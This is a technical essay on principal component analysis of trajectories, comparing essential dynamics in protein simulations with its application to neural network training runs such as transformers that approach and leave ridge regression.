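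The 24 networks of Carroll and colleagues shared one seed and differed in their training data, so they are not repeated runs either. The components were fitted to all 24 networks jointly, which makes "component 2" the same for each by construction. Carroll and colleagues trusted the bend along that component only because it matched the loss on unfamiliar rules.

A joint fit can make unrelated runs appear to share a space. If one network moves only along direction A and another only along direction B, two joint components describe both runs perfectly, even though components fitted to the first run alone describe none of the second. A joint fit is less misleading when there are many more runs than components. For 24 unrelated random walks from the same starting point, with evenly spaced checkpoints, two joint components would explain about 7% of the variance. Carroll and colleagues' two components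 explained 27.5%, so their networks do have something in common, although the shared starting weights and task could both contribute to it.

The broadest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024) compared networks with different architectures, sizes, training methods and starting weights. They represented each checkpoint by the probabilities it assigned to the possible labels, and found that the training paths lay close to one low-dimensional surface. Different architectures took distinguishable paths across it, and larger networks followed much the same surface as smaller ones, but faster. However, the map of the surface was computed from all the networks together, so it doesn't by itself show how well one network's components would describe another's path.

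*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, the 2025 follow-up, suggests why networks might agree. In a linear model, the directions in which the residuals shrink come from the training inputs, which all seeds share. The starting weights affect only how far the model moves along each direction. Components fitted to each seed separately can still disagree if the residuals shrink equally fast along two of these directions, $a$ and $b$. If one seed starts with residuals of (1, 1) and another with (1, −1), each moves to zero in a straight line, and the two lines are perpendicular. The separate first components then have an inner product of 0, although a joint fit finds the plane of $a$ and $b$. If the targets are large compared with the initial outputs, all seeds start with nearly the same residuals, and their components agree.

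The joint analysis of the Pythia models, in which the leading scores were similar for all model sizes, leaves the same ambiguity. One way to resolve it is to leave a run out. The researcher fits components $u_1, \dots, u_q$ to all the other runs and calculates how much of the omitted run's variance they explain,

$$h = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{q} u_i^\top C\, u_i}{\operatorname{tr} C} ,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the omitted run and $\operatorname{tr} C$ its total variance. Dividing $h$ by the share that the run's own $q$ components explain gives a number that is 1 if the borrowed components do equally well. It is the counterpart of the 86% that Lange and Grubmüller found for crambin. For small transformers the cost is modest, since the 2024 language model took about six hours to train on a single graphics processor.

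## Whether the largest components are the important ones

Essential dynamics ranks directions of motion only by variance, though its name implies that the directions with the most variance are the ones that matter. In the 1993 lysozyme study, the main support for that implication was that the leading components flexed the entrance to the active site. But a component can recur in every simulation of a protein and still have nothing to do with what the protein does. A high-ranking component may also describe a shape change that real proteins make without being slow, and a slow change may be irrelevant to the protein's function, so each of these properties needs its own evidence.

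### Crystal structures and faster simulations

Crystal structures offer a check that does not depend on a force field. Crystallographers have solved some proteins many times, with different mutations or bound molecules, and principal component analysis works on these structures just as it does on simulation frames. Lange and Grubmüller compared simulated motions of T4 lysozyme with 38 crystal structures of the enzyme and showed that the real molecule can make the large ones.

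However, the variance in a set of crystal structures depends on which mutants people chose to study and which shapes happened to crystallise, so it does not show how often the protein takes each shape. The agreement also does not show that the enzyme needs to close its lobes to work.

Researchers can also push a simulated protein along its components. Amadei, Linssen and colleagues (1996), in *An efficient method for sampling the essential subspace of proteins*, did this with HPr, a protein that passes on phosphate groups. Their method, essential dynamics sampling, uses constraints to move the protein along some of its essential coordinates. It covered more of the essential subspace than a comparable ordinary simulation. The resulting structures were physically allowed, judging by many geometrical properties, and the motion within the subspace resembled diffusion. Components that pointed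 towards impossible shapes would probably have produced distorted bonds or colliding atoms.

A protein under constraint may spend much of its time in shapes that are physically allowed but that a free protein hardly ever takes. Michielssens, van Erp and colleagues (2012) make this criticism of essential dynamics sampling in *Molecular Dynamics in Principal Component Space* and propose a method that keeps the probability of each shape correct. At equilibrium, masses affect how fast a molecule moves but not how often it takes each shape, so a simulator can give each component whatever mass is convenient.

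They chose masses of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the component's variance. This makes the broad components light and the narrow ones heavy. Heavy components vibrate more slowly, so the simulation can take longer time steps. The test molecule was dialanine, which consists of only two amino acids and switches between a closed and an extended shape. These are the results for 500 million steps with each choice of masses:

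| Masses | Time step (femtoseconds) | Switches between shapes | Statistical inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary atomic masses | 1 | 11,844 | 48 |
| $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ for every component | 5 | 47,912 | 8 |
| $1/\lambda$ for every component | 8 | 20,261 | 25 |
| $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ for the first component, 1,000 for the rest | 5 | 7,184 | 80 |
| $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ for the first two, 1,000 for the rest | 6 | 13,149 | 50 |
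| $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ for the first five, 1,000 for the rest | 5 | 15,092 | 32 |

Statistical inefficiency is roughly the number of correlated data points that give as much information as one independent point. It fell from 48 to 8, so the new method needed a sixth as many points for the same precision. In the plane of the first two components, the molecule's mean squared displacement reached its maximum after 20,000 steps instead of 135,000.

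The last three rows bear most directly on whether the largest components are "essential". When only the first component was light and all the others were slowed down, dialanine switched between its two shapes less often than in an ordinary simulation, even though the shapes lie at different positions along that component. With five light components, it still switched only about a third as often as when every component had a mass of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The narrow components evidently have to move before the molecule can travel along the broad ones. This fits the 1999 suggestion that the rest of a protein has to adjust whenever the large motions enter a new energy well, and it counts against the original hope of simulating the essential coordinates alone.

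The speed-up is also weak evidence that the leading component is important. Michielssens and colleagues repeated the test with components from a simulation lasting only 1 picosecond, in which the molecule never switched shape. Those components still doubled the number of switches, to 23,777. Part of the gain came from a longer time step of 8 femtoseconds, which requires knowing which directions are stiff. The method should in principle work for proteins, but the sixfold figure comes from a molecule far smaller than any protein.

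### Large motions and slow motions

Researchers often hope that the largest motions are also the slowest, since slow changes are the hardest to reach in a simulation. For springs in a thick fluid this can be true. If a direction has stiffness $k$ and friction $\gamma$, its variance is $\lambda = k_B T/k$ and it takes a time of about $\gamma/k$ to return to the centre after a displacement. The time is therefore

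$$t = \frac{\gamma}{k_B T}\,\lambda ,$$

and if the friction is the same in every direction, ranking by variance also ranks by slowness.

This link fails when atoms must cross an energy barrier to move. Suppose a group of atoms switches between two positions a distance $L$ apart and spends half its time in each. The variance is $L^2/4$ whether it switches every nanosecond or every millisecond. A loose tail that swings 1 nanometre every nanosecond has 25 times the variance of a side group that flips 0.2 nanometres once a microsecond, if both have the same mass and number of atoms.

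Pérez-Hernández, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, found that the largest motion was not the slowest in a short peptide with a fluorescent dye at one end and the amino acid tryptophan at the other. The largest motion separated the dye from the tryptophan, and it was fairly fast because the open shapes were rare and soon closed again. The slowest motions were smaller rearrangements of the two groups while they remained in contact. In the slowest, which took about 25 nanoseconds, the tryptophan moved from one face of the dye to the other.

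The team then built Markov state models of the peptide. Models that used only the first principal component, or the first four, missed the three slowest processes. With ten components, the models captured two of the three, although the estimated times were slightly too short.

Time-lagged independent component analysis ranks directions by how long the molecule's position along them persists. After subtracting the mean, it compares each state with the state a fixed delay $\tau$ later:

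$$C(\tau) = \big\langle x_t\, x_{t+\tau}^\top \big\rangle, \qquad C(\tau)\,u = \rho\, C(0)\,u .$$

$C(0)$ is the ordinary covariance matrix, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a score and the same score after the delay. The direction with the largest $\rho$ ranks first. Its correlation time is

$$t = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \rho} .$$

For example, suppose one motion has a variance of 9 and a correlation time of 1 nanosecond, while another has a variance of 1 and a correlation time of 100 nanoseconds. Principal component analysis puts the larger motion first. With a delay of 10 nanoseconds, $\rho$ is about 0.00005 for the larger motion and 0.90 for the smaller one, so the time-lagged method puts the smaller motion first.

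Because $C(0)$ appears on the right-hand side, rescaling a coordinate changes both sides equally and leaves $\rho$ unchanged. This is an advantage over principal component analysis, whose results depend on units, and it helps with the peptide data, which combine distances with numbers that describe orientation.

A single time-lagged component was enough for the peptide model to find the slowest process, which has a timescale of 20 to 25 nanoseconds. This works because, as Pérez-Hernández and colleagues showed, the leading component best approximates the slowest process among all linear combinations of the chosen coordinates, and apart from sampling error it never overestimates the timescale. The researcher still has to choose suitable coordinates. A model that used only 66 distances within the peptide missed the slowest processes, because the distances are similar whether the tryptophan is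 above or below the dye.

Neither ranking measures function. A shift of a tenth of a nanometre in the amino acids that carry out an enzyme's reaction could determine whether the reaction happens, but would add very little to the total variance. If only a side chain moved, an analysis of alpha carbons would miss the shift. To find out whether a motion matters, one has to block or change it and test whether the protein still works.

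Slowness can also be an artifact. Schultze and Grubmüller found that random walks produce cosine-like curves in the time-lagged analysis too. For a walk of 1,000 steps in 50 dimensions, the first two scores are close to cosines if the delay is short. Beyond a delay of about 90 steps, faster oscillations start to replace the cosine in the second score, and beyond about 150 steps they also appear in the first. As the delay grows, a long cosine matches its delayed copy less well, but a curve that repeats after exactly one delay still matches its own. When the repeating curve ranks above the cosine, the leading direction changes abruptly.

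These changes also appeared in the larger of the two proteins that Schultze and Grubmüller studied, which has 330 amino acids. Its scores looked very much like those of a 40-dimensional random walk, including apparent clusters that one could easily mistake for stable shapes. The paper's abstract describes the protein results in general as similar to random walks. But the smaller protein, with 162 amino acids, showed no such resemblance, so its three clusters may well be real.

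The time-lagged method has a more serious problem for most training runs. Schultze and Grubmüller showed that if a trajectory has as many dimensions as time steps, its coordinates drop out of the equation, so the resulting curves are the same for practically any data. The same happens when a network has more outputs than checkpoints, because for any curve, some direction in output space will then follow it. A single run of Carroll and colleagues has far more outputs than checkpoints. An analyst could first reduce the outputs to a few principal components, but that would bring back the ranking by variance. The usual version of the method also averages over forward and backward pairs of states, which makes sense for a protein in equilibrium but not for a network that is learning.

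### What the extreme outputs of a language model had in common

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that principal components may not be directly interpretable. For their language model, they mainly interpreted the two forms, which are points in output space that the training path seemed to circle for a while. They treated each form as a list of outputs, subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation, and read the text around the most extreme values.

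The first form, at step 7,000, tracked whether the next token starts a new word. Hoogland and colleagues describe it informally as a heuristic for keeping words short. Its coordinates along the three components are 99, −5 and 14, so it points within 9 degrees of the first component. They found the same word-boundary pattern in that component, but this is almost inevitable given the small angle, so the two observations should count as one.

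The second form, at step 17,700, was connected with repeated patterns, in which token A is followed by token B and the same pair appears again later in the text. In one example, from a passage about a space mission to Europa, the pieces of the name recurred 56 tokens later. Such patterns were unusually common among the entries more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. They were also common among the most negative entries, although the first ones the team lists are the unreadable characters mentioned earlier.

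This form has coordinates −21, 33 and 30, so it lies 48 degrees from the second component. Hoogland and colleagues report that the second component did not show the same concentration of repeated patterns. If the interpretation is right, the meaningful direction was a mixture of all three components, and looking at them one at a time would have missed it. This would support the importance of the essential subspace, but not of the individual components.

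The timing supports this interpretation. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the model developed induction heads, parts of its attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Hoogland and colleagues measured this from the model's attention patterns, without using the principal components. The second form appeared 700 steps after that period ended.

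The method's weakness is that the researchers looked for a pattern after seeing the outputs. If 10,000 outputs have a roughly Gaussian distribution, about 1,600 lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, and a reader is likely to find something that many of them share. The team compared the pattern's frequency with its frequency in ordinary text, which shows that the pattern is over-represented but doesn't rule out another pattern that fits better. Choosing the pattern from half of the tokens and testing it on the other half would reduce this problem.

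Hoogland and colleagues also took the forms and their accompanying turning points as support for the boundaries between stages of training. The 1993 method was used to find directions in which a protein moves, and the moment at which a score turned had no special meaning.

### Transformers that approached ridge regression and then left it

Carroll and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because they knew exactly what two of the possible solutions looked like. In each example, their transformers received eight input numbers $x$ and had to predict $y$, which was $w \cdot x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$, where the vector $w$ is the hidden rule.

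Ridge regression estimates the rule from the examples alone. If the rows of $X$ are the previous inputs and $Y$ contains the previous results, the estimate is

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y .$$

The other solution requires the network to have memorised the $M$ rules in the training data, $w_1, \dots, w_M$, and takes their weighted average:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\, w_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_m = \sum_j (y_j - w_m \cdot x_j)^2 .$$

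Ridge regression and the memorising solution can give very different estimates, even with a single input number. Suppose the memorised rules are slopes of 1 and −1, and the only example so far is $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.44. The memorising solution estimates 0.999, because a slope of 1 fits the example far better than a slope of −1. Memorising is better if the true slope is 1, but if the true slope is a new one, say 0.5, the memorising solution will be wrong however many examples follow.

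Of the 24 networks, the 12 with 128 rules or fewer ended near the memorising solution, the ten with 362 or more ended near ridge regression, and the two with 182 and 256 ended in between. The seven with 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then left it for the memorising solution, so their predictions for unfamiliar rules improved and later got worse. The team calls this "transient ridge".

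| Rules in training | Step with the lowest loss on unfamiliar rules | Closest solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

In the plane of the first two components, networks trained on very few rules went straight to the memorising solution. With more rules, the path bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. The second component turned when loss on unfamiliar rules was lowest. Diffusion alone would not easily explain this, because all 24 networks had the same checkpoints and learning-rate schedule, so random walks should have turned at about the same time.

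The reference solutions make this a stronger test than reading extreme outputs. Their formulas were fixed before the analysis and specify all 8,192 outputs, so the researchers could not pick a convenient pattern afterwards. A negative result was also possible, since the paths might never have come near either solution. The researchers could also measure each network's distance from both solutions in the full output space.

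The second component depended most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence, which are among the early predictions where the two solutions differ most.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In a Bayesian analysis of $n$ examples, a solution with loss $\ell$ and local learning coefficient $c$ has a cost of roughly

$$n\ell + c \log n ,$$

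and the solution with the lowest cost is the most probable. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training rules but can be simpler. Suppose the memorising solution lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises $c$ by 50. Ridge regression is then preferable up to about 54,500 examples. If the loss falls by only 0.005, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. More rules make the two solutions more alike, which shrinks the difference in loss and should delay the switch.

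The measurements partly fit this account. Among the networks that ended near the memorising solution, the estimated coefficient rose with the number of rules and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detours began. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules. The theory also predicts that any network with a finite number of rules will eventually leave ridge regression, but those with 362 or more had not left it within 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons, but don't settle on one. They also note that ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is only an analogy.

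The first component had the most variance, but it mainly followed each network's loss on the test sequences, which an ordinary loss curve shows just as well. The second component separated memorising from generalising. Lower components also contained useful information, since the 128-rule network's departure from ridge regression was especially sharp in the plot of components 2 and 4.

The experiment's design also helped the second component rank so high. The number of training rules determines whether a network memorises or generalises, so pooling all the networks guaranteed a lot of variance between the two kinds. The same contrast might have ranked much lower in an analysis of only the networks with unlimited rules.

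### Two tests that are still missing

Neither Hoogland and colleagues nor Carroll and colleagues report moving a network along a component to see what happens, as the HPr study did with a protein. One way would be to copy a checkpoint with outputs $a_t$ and train the copy briefly to minimise

$$\lVert f_w(x) - (a_t + \varepsilon u) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $u$ is the component and $\varepsilon$ the size of the push. The researcher would then test the copy on different inputs, since the change on the original ones is there by construction. For example, pushing a 128-rule transformer along the second component, away from ridge regression, should make it worse on unfamiliar rules. Pushing a second copy equally far along a low-variance component would provide a comparison. If that did as much damage, high variance would be a poor guide to importance.

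The other missing test concerns rare behaviours. For each output $i$, one can calculate how much of its variance the first $q$ components explain:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{q} \lambda_k\, u_{k,i}^2}{C_{ii}} .$$

Components can explain most of the variance across all outputs but very little of it for a few. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 outputs reveal a rare behaviour and jump by 5 units after 40% of a run, while all the others jump by 0.5 units after 60%. The first component explains 95% of the total variance but only about half the variance of the ten rare outputs. Reconstructing those ten outputs from the first component also puts more than 90% of their change at 60% of the run, when the other outputs jump, instead of at 40%, when it happened.

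A low $R_i$ is therefore a clear warning, but a high $R_i$ can be misleading, because any two changes that each happen once in a run tend to be correlated. If none of the chosen inputs triggers the behaviour, it cannot show up in any component. Researchers interested in a particular rare behaviour have to measure it directly on inputs that trigger it, as Carroll and colleagues did by testing their networks on unfamiliar rules.
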